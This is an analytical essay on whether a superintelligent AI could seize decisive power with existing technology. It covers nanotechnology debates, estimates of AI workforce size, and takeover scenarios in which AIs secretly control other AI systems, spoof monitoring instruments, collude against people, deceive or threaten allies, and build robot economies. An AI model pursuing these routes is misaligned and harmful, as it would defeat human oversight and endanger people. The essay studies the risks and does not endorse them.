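# Whether a superintelligent AI could gain decisive power with existing technology alone

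## The argument that predictable designs are not decisive ones

A superintelligent AI usually means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at almost every kind of intellectual work. People who study the risks of building one have long asked whether, and how quickly, it could use its intelligence to gain control of the physical world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this outcome its standard name, a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Even the strongest army in the world does not have such an advantage while its rivals can hold out. The definition also includes leads that do not come from invention, such as having more factories or better organisation.

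Much of the argument about speed has focused on nanotechnology, which, in the sense the engineer Eric Drexler popularized in the 1980s, means machines with molecules for working parts and every atom in a planned place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, has described an AI that orders custom DNA online and gets a laboratory to mix the products, producing crude molecular machines that can build better ones. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes devices that double in number every hour, which an AI a few months ahead of its rivals could plausibly use to destroy them all. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen quickly because they think the engineering mostly requires thought. They suppose that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than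 people, and they do not expect the testing to take very long.

Sceptics doubt that an AI could tell by thought alone whether a new machine would work once built. This doubt leads to a broader argument, which applies beyond nanotechnology, that any design an AI could trust without testing would be too ordinary to give it decisive power.

### Bridges and chemical reactions

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will have to carry at most 1,000 tonnes, and knows that the calculation may be off by 10 percent. A bridge built for 1,500 tonnes will stand either way. Drexler describes the same method in his book *Radical Abundance* (2013), in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces. He writes that a scientist might want to know why the prediction is off, but the engineer can "Add a 50 percent margin of safety, and move on." The method works because it is safe to make the bridge too strong.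 Surplus steel costs money but does little other harm.

The modelable regime is the range of designs whose behaviour engineers can predict well enough to build them without long trial and error. Bridges are well within this range, but many chemical reactions are outside it.

Molecules react when heat carries them over an energy barrier, and the reaction rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in a simulated barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of nearly 50, and an error of 0.3 electronvolts changes it by a factor of about a hundred thousand. When reactions compete, the difference between their barriers largely determines which product forms, and a simulation whose error exceeds that difference cannot predict even the main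 product. Chemists have no obvious way to compensate for such errors, as engineers can by adding more steel to a structure.

One of the simplest steps in Drexler's programme has been hard to predict. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who wanted to build a molecular factory, worked with colleagues to simulate a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. The tool may pull the pair away with it. In their first simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation, it succeeded every time. Experiment could have settled the question, but a group at the University of Nottingham that set out to work on diamond got only a few poorly resolved images of the surface in ten months and switched to silicon.

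### Exploratory engineering

Drexler thinks that engineers can nonetheless predict far ahead if they are selective about what they predict. His method, exploratory engineering, uses known physical law and wide safety margins to work out what people could build with tools they do not yet have. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as an ordinary design does.

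Drexler's standard precedent is the rocket. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he recalls that early in the twentieth century nobody had the metalworking or engineering experience to build a large space vehicle. Physicists did understand rocket propulsion well, so Konstantin Tsiolkovsky could show that rockets would reach space, decades before one did. *Theoretical Applied Science*, a text named after Drexler's other term for the method, gives wormholes and good long-range weather forecasts as examples of what the method cannot predict. Wormholes depend on physics that is too new, and the forecasts would need a scientific advance whose timing nobody can predict.

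The margins can be enormous. In 1998 Freitas published a design for an artificial red blood cell, a pressure vessel of diamond or corundum one thousandth of a millimetre across. By his conservative estimate, which Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *If Anyone Builds It*, the vessel would withstand 100,000 atmospheres. His design filled it to only 1,000, a hundredfold margin, and he still calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler likewise analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because rods were easier to calculate than electronics. He did not suggest that they would make the best computers.

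Drexler also argues that engineers can bound what they cannot predict. Nobody can calculate the swirls in turbulent water inside a pipe, but the pipe limits their size, and the water still reaches the tap. Pool balls have simpler physics than turbulence, but each collision magnifies small errors of aim, and after about ten collisions the faint jostling of heat would randomise the paths even of perfect balls on a frictionless table. A system is in the modelable regime if its errors stay within limits, as they do in the pipe, instead of growing, as they do over a long chain of collisions.

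Drexler wants well-understood parts, but he openly acknowledges that the understanding may come from testing. Engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. The values in the table come from tests in which people pulled samples until they broke. The bridge needs no new experiments because other people have already tested the steel.

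The method also doesn't yield dates. The economist Robin Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, makes this complaint in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. He points out that a calculation of what mature nanotechnology could do is consistent with its arriving after centuries of steady progress, and that the speed of a jet plane never implied that the first industrial nation could conquer the world. His own guess, 27 years after Drexler's first book, was one to three centuries more. A reply under his post accepts that figure for human researchers but disputes it for machine ones. The objection is fair, though it again raises the question of how much of the work is thinking. Drexler's own record on dates is poor. According to a commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he expected in 1995 that complete assemblers would exist by 2026. He later warned in an opinion piece for the Oxford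 Martin School that the path would not be short.

### Designing nanomachines without experiments

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* gives the fullest version of the sceptics' case. It accepts that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have tested the chips exhaustively and the chips behave as their data sheets predict when used as specified. Nanomachine designers have no comparable catalogue of tested parts, and compiling one would require making the molecules and measuring them. The essay argues that even 10,000 blind attempts in parallel probably would not substitute for that work, because the necessary data do not yet exist anywhere.

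An AI could try to close the gap with simulation. The basic equations are known, but present computers cannot solve them in full for anything as large as a machine, so chemists use approximations that leave terms out. They usually learn whether a missing term matters in a new setting by comparing the result with a measurement. Several commenters on the essay think this is too pessimistic, because an AI could check a fast method against a slower, more accurate one, or against the large stock of published data. It would also need the detailed physics only for its basic building blocks, much as chip designers simulate one transistor in detail and then treat it as a simple component. That would make the problem much smaller, but it would not supply measurements of surfaces and tools that nobody has made.

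The physicist Richard Jones took a more moderate line in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors or broken physical laws in Drexler's book, but some vital components remained "black boxes". He thought that Drexler's supporters underrated how strongly surfaces stick together at the nanoscale and how heat keeps everything there in motion. Jones also saw a large gap in the route from the tools then available to the finished machines, and the supporters disagreed about that route. In the discussion below the post, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty added that in the fifteen years since IBM researchers first arranged single atoms, nobody had demonstrated even one of the assembly steps that *Nanosystems* relies on.

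In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said that "soft" nanotechnology, made of proteins and DNA in water, is hard to design but fairly easy to make, while "hard" nanotechnology, made of stiff materials like diamond, is simple to design but so far impossible to make. He also granted that trial and error tends to beat computation in drug design. An AI that needed results quickly would have to start with soft nanotechnology, where prediction is least reliable.

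Protein folding is the best evidence that a superintelligence might be able to predict how its designs would behave. According to one reply to the essay, people insisted in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, but AlphaFold 2, a system well short of general intelligence, later did so for proteins in general. The same reply makes a seemingly stronger point, that a designer can choose the few proteins that fold especially predictably. In these, one outcome has far lower energy than its competitors, which leaves a margin for error. Sceptics answer that some regions of AlphaFold's predictions still have low confidence, and that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know what it will do. They could add that AlphaFold learned from a public archive of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and that no such archive exists for diamond machinery.

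The example is a reason to be wary of calling a prediction problem unsolvable, but it also shows intelligence relying on experiments that other people had already run.

### The argument in premises

The modelable-regime argument has no canonical text. The version below is a reconstruction from the nanotechnology debate.

1. Decisive power needs new artifacts, meaning machines or processes that nobody has built.
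2. New artifacts strong enough to be decisive lie outside the modelable regime.
3. Work outside the modelable regime needs experiments, and experiments are slow.
4. So intelligence alone gives no quick decisive strategic advantage.

Not all critics of nanotechnology would accept this argument. The nanobots essay supports something like the second and third premises but rejects the first, remarking that an AI has many other ways to take control of people and institutions.

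Drexler's defenders dispute the second premise, arguing that a machine can be conservative in design and still overwhelming in effect. Freitas's artificial blood cell, for example, gives up a factor of 100 for safety but keeps a 236-fold advantage over the natural cell. If the same holds for weapons and factories, strength and predictability do not conflict as the argument requires. Freitas and Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that most technical problems have several solutions, so a flaw in one design seldom rules out the whole idea.

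These are good points about finished machines, but weaker ones about how to build them. Nobody can make Freitas's vessel, and if building the first copy of a design requires chemistry that nobody can predict, the design is for practical purposes outside the modelable regime. The defenders must then rely on the third premise and argue that the experiments would be few and quick. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this, but they offer it as a best guess. The essay expects the work to take years, though it concedes that highly automated factories and capable humanoid robots would shorten the wait.

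The existing-technology reply disputes only the first premise. If an AI could win by producing and directing machines that factories already make, on a scale no rival could match, it would not matter how hard nanomachines are to predict. *If Anyone Builds It* takes a similar view. It expects a superintelligence to find something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but says that humanity would lose even if the AI did not.

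The strength of the reply depends on what counts as existing technology, and there are three grades. Technology in production means machines that people make and use today, such as a microchip from a supplier's catalogue. Rearranged technology means known components put together in new numbers, layouts or combinations, such as the engineer's new circuit board. A new design is a machine or process that nobody has built, even if it rests on known science, as Freitas's blood cell does.

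The chip is inside the modelable regime because its makers have tested it, while the blood cell is outside, at least until somebody finds a way to make one. New arrangements of existing technology are harder to classify. A circuit board usually works because its chips connect through a few well-specified pins and otherwise have little effect on each other. Pool balls are also known components, but the outcome of the tenth collision is still a matter of chance. An AI that ran a million familiar machines at unfamiliar speed would be relying on them to interact as predictably as the chips do.

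## The case that no new invention is needed

The existing-technology reply draws on several essays, mostly written with other opponents in mind, rather than a single founding text. The best known is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published on Cold Takes in 2022. His main argument left out superintelligence because he thought the danger did not depend on it. He assumed only that an AI could do whatever a person can do working remotely at a computer, and he set aside the question of why AIs would attack anybody. Even so, he argued, AIs could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and controlling more resources.

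### How many workers the computers could run

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, and the argument relies on this difference. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that computer chips perform. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and that each copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If the training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies at once for the next year.

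That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. It is also 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at about 5 billion. He treated that number of copies as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power.

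The inputs are dated. They come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky placed the first human-level system around 2036. His training run is nearly 50,000 times the size of GPT-4's, based on the GPT-4 figure in William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect power supplies and other constraints to stop the growth of training runs at about a fifth the size of Karnofsky's. If an AI reaches human level sooner, on a smaller run, there will be fewer computers to run it on. At a hundred times GPT-4's training, the same division gives fewer than 700,000 copies.

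Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises a different problem. A developer that used its training computers to run millions of copies of an AI would have nowhere to train its next model. This is a good objection to a forecast of what companies will do, but it has less force in a struggle for power, where a government could order every machine onto one task.

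Researchers have since based estimates on the hardware that companies own. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that AI could already do. GPT-5 was producing roughly 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. If each token does as much work as a token of human thought, that output equals the work of 80 million people. If the conversion is based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs to finish a software task of known length, the output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch's 90 percent interval for its combined estimate runs from 400,000 to 300 million. At Karnofsky's figure for running costs, the same hardware would support only about 1.2 million copies, so he may have overestimated what it costs to run a worker.

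*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of memory chips, the scarcest component, to estimate how many AI agents the new hardware could run at once by the end of 2027. The estimate is 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Agents can work around the clock, which is 4.2 times a forty-hour week, so Li and Bye equate them with 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

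A workforce of the size Karnofsky imagined may be possible about nine years earlier than he assumed. But it would use the whole world's hardware, while he was counting one developer's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An actor with a tenth of the new hardware could run 3 to 17 million top-level agents.

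Estimates for the present are lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, partly by calculating how many the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for. That method measures demand as much as what the chips could do.

The premise about ability is also not yet fully true. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee. But a superintelligence would meet that standard by definition, and it would not need such large numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its computing power.

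### Ordinary weapons, better strategists

A large population of AIs might still need new inventions to win. Karnofsky mentions several ways it could win: building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, penetrating computer systems widely enough to disable or control most other people's equipment, or developing extremely powerful weapons. Only the weapons clearly require a new design, but he does not say that the AIs could win without them.

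A 2023 essay argues that people defending the case for AI risk were wrong to answer sceptics with nanotechnology, because fairly straightforward advances in familiar weapons and robots would be enough in the hands of better strategists. Its example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

In the essay's scenario, an AI gains hidden control over the leading AI systems. People then spend a few years putting those systems in charge of their economies and armed forces, because automation is profitable and nobody wants to fall behind. By the end, the AI directs most of the equipment, and people cannot trust the instruments they use to check on it. The essay describes the final defeat of humanity as easy from there and automating the economy as the hard part, since an AI that won too early would inherit power stations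 and factories with nobody to run them.

The author supports this with lopsided contests from the past, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. People have also killed about 80 percent of the world's chimpanzees in a century without trying to exterminate them, mostly by ordinary means such as clearing forest and poaching. The comparison shows that a much more intelligent species can overpower another without a remarkable weapon. It is less useful for explaining how an AI would get started, because an AI would at first need people to keep its power stations running, and people never depended on chimpanzees in that way.

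One reader of the essay replied that an AI would not have to automate everything. It would need mining, transport, computing and arms production, but it could ignore farming and medicine. Another reader objected that the scenario works only if the AIs all take the same side and people give up control of dangerous equipment, and that neither follows from the AIs being clever. The essay suggests reasons to expect both: superhuman AIs would probably find it easier to make credible commitments to each other than to people, and competition would push governments to automate. These are plausible guesses about politics and AI motives that engineering cannot settle.

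The futurist Alexey Turchin reaches a similar view in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He sees why Yudkowsky's version of the argument relies on nanotechnology. Molecular machines would be hard to see, quick to build, independent of human workers and able to act everywhere at once, and would also give the AI better computers. But many people think both nanotechnology and superintelligence are unlikely, so he asks whether an AI could still destroy humanity if neither is possible.

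Turchin thinks a superintelligent AI could gain decisive power with existing technology alone, provided it had robots that could keep themselves and its computers running without people. In his scenario, the AI takes power in one country through human figureheads, has robots build more robots there, and then defeats everyone else with known kinds of weapons. Many of the robots would be humanoid because they would have to operate machinery designed for people. He considers chip factories the main difficulty and suggests that construction might take around a year.

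That is a demanding schedule, because he also expects that the robotic economy would have to grow to about the size of the world's. A country that started with a quarter of world output would need two doublings, but one that started with 1 percent would need nearly seven, or one about every eight weeks. Turchin admits that such an economy would be hard to hide and most vulnerable while it was growing. He also notes that the delay would give other AIs time to take over countries of their own.

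His claim that robotic infrastructure is necessary holds only if the AI wants to control a world without people, which a decisive strategic advantage does not require. Without independent robots, an AI could still rule over people by making them do the work, or destroy humanity and itself together.

Neither scenario relies only on existing technology. The 2023 essay includes advances in familiar weapons, and both it and Turchin include engineered biological agents as possible means. An untested agent of that kind would be a new design whose behaviour nobody could reliably predict, so the modelable-regime argument applies to it as much as to nanomachines. The reply is stronger where it relies on robots, drones and computers.

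### Replication, coordination and mass deployment

The phrase "speed, scale and coordination" covers three mechanisms, and an AI could have some without the others. For example, it might copy factories quickly but use them badly, or run an army very well without adding any vehicles to it.

Replication means that AIs, robots and factories make more of themselves. Software replication is limited by the supply of chips and the cost of running each copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year at a given level of ability, as hardware grew 2.5-fold and running costs fell to a tenth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found a smaller but still large increase in the capacity to run agents, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

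Physical replication assumes much more. Machines would have to take over almost all skilled labour, including manual work, and supplies of energy and materials would have to keep up. If both happened, the result would be an industrial explosion, in which machines build more of the machines that do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely once AI has sped up research, although they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They argue that controlling a robot is largely a software problem, which is where AI should help most, and that costs should fall as production grows. Solar panels followed this pattern, with the price per watt dropping more than 200-fold since 1976. They expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

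Replication alone would give its owner an enormous industrial lead, but the owner would still have to use that lead to build weapons or make other countries dependent. Replication could be decisive almost by itself if the owner's industry outgrew everyone else's combined before rivals reacted. Otherwise, rivals could copy the factories or attack them.

Coordination means getting more from the people and machines that already exist. For this to work, present organisations must waste a lot, the copies of an AI must want the same thing, and they must be able to split up a large job and combine the results. Karnofsky says little about how they would do this, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

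Coordinating many AI agents is probably harder than getting them to exchange messages. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report that Epoch AI summarises, argues that even millions of automated researchers may make limited progress if nobody knows how to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Experience with very large groups of agents is recent and not very encouraging. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as the first case of tens of thousands of them interacting in messy real-world conditions, whereas most earlier demonstrations had involved tens or hundreds. The agents' posts included cryptocurrency scams and discussions of what the most popular posts had in common. Because these agents had different owners and no common task, their behaviour is weak evidence of what copies of one system could do together, though it does show that connecting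 many agents is not enough to produce an organisation.

Coordinating one side's forces better would be decisive only if those forces were already close to winning, or if people now use their equipment very badly. The 2023 essay relies on a more powerful version, in which the AI coordinates machines on every side and needs no weapons of its own because it directs everyone else's. Karnofsky gives the same answer to people who expect rival companies and governments to balance one another. That balance doesn't protect them if their AIs are willing to work together against them. This kind of coordination could be decisive without any further production, but only after people had put AI in charge of enough machines.

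Mass deployment means using known weapons and robots in numbers that no rival can match. For this to work, quantity would have to make up for limited quality, defenders would have to be unable to respond in kind, and something would have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* highlights a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, about fully automated armed drones in the millions or billions. Drones are already in production, but a billion of them under one command would be a new arrangement of existing technology, and nobody has experience of how such a force behaves.

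Of the three mechanisms, mass deployment depends most on the other two, since someone has to build and direct the drones. Given enough years, human-run factories could make a very large number of them without help from AI. Mass deployment can explain why a superintelligence could win quickly only if most of the speed comes from replication or from an arsenal that people have already built.

### A state with an AI and an AI on its own

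The reply also means different things depending on whether the AI seeks power for itself or helps someone else take it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) worries about both. He imagines a "country" of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that it could also help an existing bad actor do so. For the second case, The Decoder lists four tools that he thinks autocracies could use against their own citizens, none of which depends on molecular machinery: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI.

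A state and an independent AI would begin with different resources, so their cases need different premises.

| Premise | A state directing its AI | An AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does what its owner wants | Needed throughout | Must be false |
| AIs cooperate against people | Not needed | Needed once there are many AIs, including those of rival owners |
| A secure site with power and computers | The state has one | The AI must obtain one |
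| Factories and weapons | The state owns them or can order them | The AI must buy them, build them or gain control of other people's |
| An economy that runs without people | Useful for speed | Needed only if the AI wants to outlast people |
| Rivals cannot retaliate effectively | Needed | Needed, although the AI has different things to lose |

A state would need fewer new resources. Governments already have land, power stations, arms factories and the legal authority to requisition more, so they could begin copying factories as soon as the AI was able to run them. Their difficulty would be keeping control of the AI. A government that put an AI in charge of its industry and army would be relying on the AI's obedience just when disobedience would do it the most harm.

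An independent AI starts without property or legal authority. Karnofsky thinks it would first need an "AI headquarters", a place where it could run servers and build equipment without interference. He does not think keeping AIs scarce would remove the danger, because computers are for rent everywhere and one AI that got free could use them to make more AIs. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

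Turchin's scenario connects the two cases because his AI acquires a state's resources by taking over a state. Any argument that gives an AI both a government's factories and complete freedom from human wishes needs some such step. In Turchin's account, the takeover depends on manipulating people and on local politics, and he thinks methods that worked in one country might fail in another. His scenario avoids the sceptic's question about untested machines but raises a similar one about untested persuasion.

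### Whether software needs hands

Karnofsky argues that people should worry about AIs even if they have no bodies. He is responding to the most common objection to an AI acting for itself, which is that a program cannot pick anything up. He asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them, and that the same reasoning applies to AIs.

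The thought experiment works because so much physical activity already starts with a message. An AI with money could hire people, sign contracts and order goods, and Karnofsky expects that it could also win allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment. It could operate robots and military equipment remotely. According to Fortune, Amodei says that a hostile AI that failed to get people to obey it could still build robots or take over internet-connected devices and infrastructure.

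These replies show that an AI could act in the physical world, but not that it could do so quickly or on a large scale. Hired people work at human speed, and they may ask questions or refuse. Remote control works only on machines that already exist and are connected, and most factories, mines and power stations still need people on site. An AI that relied on hired people and existing machines might plan a thousand times faster than its rivals and still have to wait months for a building to be finished.

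The answer that best fits the existing-technology reply is that people will give AIs the physical means to act. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AIs in control of large numbers of robots, vehicles and weapons because doing so will be profitable. The 2023 essay makes the same prediction, and one of its readers remarks that people will happily cooperate with the part of the plan that involves automating the economy. If so, an AI would not have to build an industrial base in secret, because it could wait until it already ran one. Karnofsky compares such an AI to a population that does not rise up until it sees a real chance of success.

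Much of the timing would then depend on how fast people automate. An AI that waited for them might need no inventions and could still win suddenly, but only after ordinary companies had spent years building, testing and installing the machines it would use.

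## The case that the difficulty moves rather than disappears

Sceptics can accept the existing-technology reply's claim about machines. Drones and lathes already work, so an AI that builds only such machines doesn't have to simulate their chemistry and can skip the experiments that nanomachines would need. It would still have to pay for the machines and build them, use them against people who fight back, get other people's help, and avoid attack until it had enough machines. On this view, the AI has exchanged one hard problem for four others, and extra intelligence helps with only part of each.

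### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, gives a useful list of what limits intelligence. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking, in the same way, what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

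He names five limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take time to grow, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where he doubts that even superintelligent theorists would do drastically better without more results from accelerators. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. Human laws, habits and institutions slow things down. Physical laws also set limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

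Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less over time, except for physical laws, which will stay fixed. A clever enough AI could help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals. A critic in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he still gives the limits too much weight, and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of them.

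Amodei was writing about curing diseases and reducing poverty, so his list of limits may not fully fit a struggle for power. He assumes that a well-intentioned AI would respect human laws. An AI trying to take control would not, so part of the fourth limit disappears. But it could also face enemies willing to attack its facilities, which the list leaves out because the projects he had in mind have no enemies. His later warning that such AIs could take over the world is consistent with the list if the limits mainly cause delay.

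For an AI or a government that seeks power with known machines, the list turns into something like this:

| Limit | What more intelligence can loosen | What it cannot loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and construction time | Design, scheduling, choice of suppliers, avoidable mistakes | The size of the first stock of machines, and the time that concrete, shipping and machining take |
| Unpredictability of opponents | Speed of reaction, and plans that work against many different responses | The growth of small errors in long forecasts, and choices that opponents have not yet made |
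| Dependence on human cooperation | Persuasion, pay, and finding the few people whose help matters | The pace at which people work, and the need for them until robots can replace them |
| Exposure during the build-up | Disguising the purpose of a site, and protecting its computers | The site's size, power use and heat, and the weapons that rivals already have |

The table is a reconstruction, and the boundary between its last two columns moves with time. For example, robots could eventually remove most of the third limit, but someone has to build them first.

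### Slow steps and unpredictable opponents

Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build, with 6 for design and planning and 18 for pouring foundations, waiting for equipment and installing it. An AI that did all the planning instantly would still need 18 months. Thinking even faster would save no more time unless the AI also found a way to shorten the physical work.

Economists call the slow steps weak links. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. In a talk covered in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate that unlimited productivity in software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, because everything else would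 still take as long as before.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) states the point formally. It calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in total output means that either the economy does ever more of the task or one more unit of it becomes ever more valuable. If at least one essential physical task is a bottleneck that machines cannot take over at any cost, the economy will still need human labour even with infinite computing power. This result depends on the assumption that such a task exists. People who expect an industrial explosion assume that capable robots will leave none.

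Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) answers Jones the same way. A weak link stops holding back the rest once machines take it over too, so the post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The paper behind the talk, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), partly supports this answer. Within a given task, the productivity of machines has historically risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of people, so a slow step tends to speed up after automation. The two sides mostly disagree about when robots will be good enough to do the physical steps.

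Jones thinks that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker can do great harm by breaking one link. This matters more for power than for growth. An actor that wants to dominate its rivals only has to be stronger than they are, and wrecking their financial systems or power grids might be quicker than outbuilding them. But sabotage doesn't give the attacker more factories or soldiers, and it gives the victims a strong reason to use whatever weapons still work.

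The second limit is how the victims would respond. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued for this limit in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking and software engineering, but think its advantage shrinks in long-range strategy, because the world contains many agents who are each hard to predict and who together make it chaotic.

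If the error in a forecast of a chaotic system doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A millionfold improvement adds about twenty days. The forecast's useful range grows with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy, so an enormous advantage in intelligence could bring only a modest advantage in foresight.

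Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, below doctors at about 1.2, yet they earned three times as much. This suggests that running a large organisation takes something besides test-taking ability. But the figures are very weak evidence about a superintelligence, since all these men fell within a narrow human range. Companies may also choose their leaders for confidence or connections, in which case the figures would reflect how boards choose leaders rather than what strategy requires.

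A better objection is that winning does not always require prediction. Someone balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict where it will lean in a minute, but keeps it upright by correcting it many times a second. A chess program likewise does not have to guess its opponent's next move if it has a good reply to whatever the opponent plays. Amodei imagines AIs that take ten cognitive actions for every human one, and an AI that could correct its mistakes that quickly might cope well with surprises. It could quickly revise orders, messages and software, but if it spent a year building the wrong kind of fleet, it could not quickly replace it.

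The AI might then build far more than it expects to need, as an engineer adds steel to a bridge whose load is uncertain. This is probably the most natural defence of the existing-technology reply, since known factories are good at producing large quantities. But a rival, unlike the load on a bridge, can react to the added strength. If it sees an army grow to three times the size it can resist, it may arm itself, find allies or attack early, so building the margin may change how much force the AI needs.

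### Human help and exposure

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study the social effects of AI, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. They object to the view that a superintelligence would sweep such obstacles away, which they call technological determinism. They link to *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example, although that essay lists limits on what intelligence can achieve.

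Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but new drugs must then go through years of clinical trials. They think most people who notice this bottleneck stop their analysis too early, and they go on to ask whether simulation or different regulation could make the trials faster. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) connects this to economics, noting that organisational and political change can itself be the weak link.

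This thesis is about whole societies, and it does not apply directly to a bid for power. For AI to transform medicine, thousands of hospitals, companies and regulators have to change how they work. An actor seeking control needs to change only its own organisation and whatever it takes from others by force. A government that can order its factories to automate is less constrained by professional norms than a hospital is. The thesis is a stronger objection to versions of the reply in which an AI waits for people to put it in charge of the economy and the armed forces, because the AI can then move only as fast as the organisations Kapoor and colleagues describe.

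Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked a narrower question about what an AI would need to kill everyone. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and found that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but they could not rule it out.

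Vermeer's team concluded that the AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough, and keep operating after there were no people left to maintain it.

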